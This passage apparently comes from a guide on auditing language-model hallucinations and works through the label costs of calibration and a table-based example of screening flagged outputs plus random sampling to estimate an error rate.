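Calibration can take more labels than an ordinary audit. If a model answers 60% of prompts correctly, an auditor has to check about 1,670 prompts to find 1,000 that it answers correctly. Labeling one answer to each of those prompts would already be enough to estimate the hallucination rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Calibration is worth the effort only if the auditor then wants to screen many more outputs.

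### Choosing which outputs to label first

These scores are best used to decide which outputs a person should check first. Suppose a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 50 repeated errors and 50 varying ones, all hallucinations, and a screening method flags 10% of the valid outputs, 80% of the varying errors and 10% of the repeated ones.

| Outputs | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 900 | 90 | 810 |
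| Varying errors | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Repeated errors | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

Although only 10% of valid outputs are flagged, two thirds of the flags are false alarms because valid outputs far outnumber hallucinations. Screening still helps, since someone who labels the 135 flagged outputs finds 45 hallucinations, compared with about 14 in 135 outputs chosen at random.

But counting only those 45 would give a hallucination rate of 4.5% instead of 10% and leave out nearly all the repeated errors. As in the worked audit of references, the auditor also has to label a random sample of the outputs that the method passed.

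If the auditor labels another 135 outputs from that group, about 9 will be hallucinated. Scaling this up to all 865 outputs in the group and adding the 45 hallucinations already found gives an estimated rate of roughly 10%, with a margin of 3.3 points. Labeling 270 outputs chosen at random from the whole batch would give a margin of 3.1 points. In this example, screening doubles the number of hallucinations found, from about 27 to 54, but doesn't make the estimated rate any more precise.
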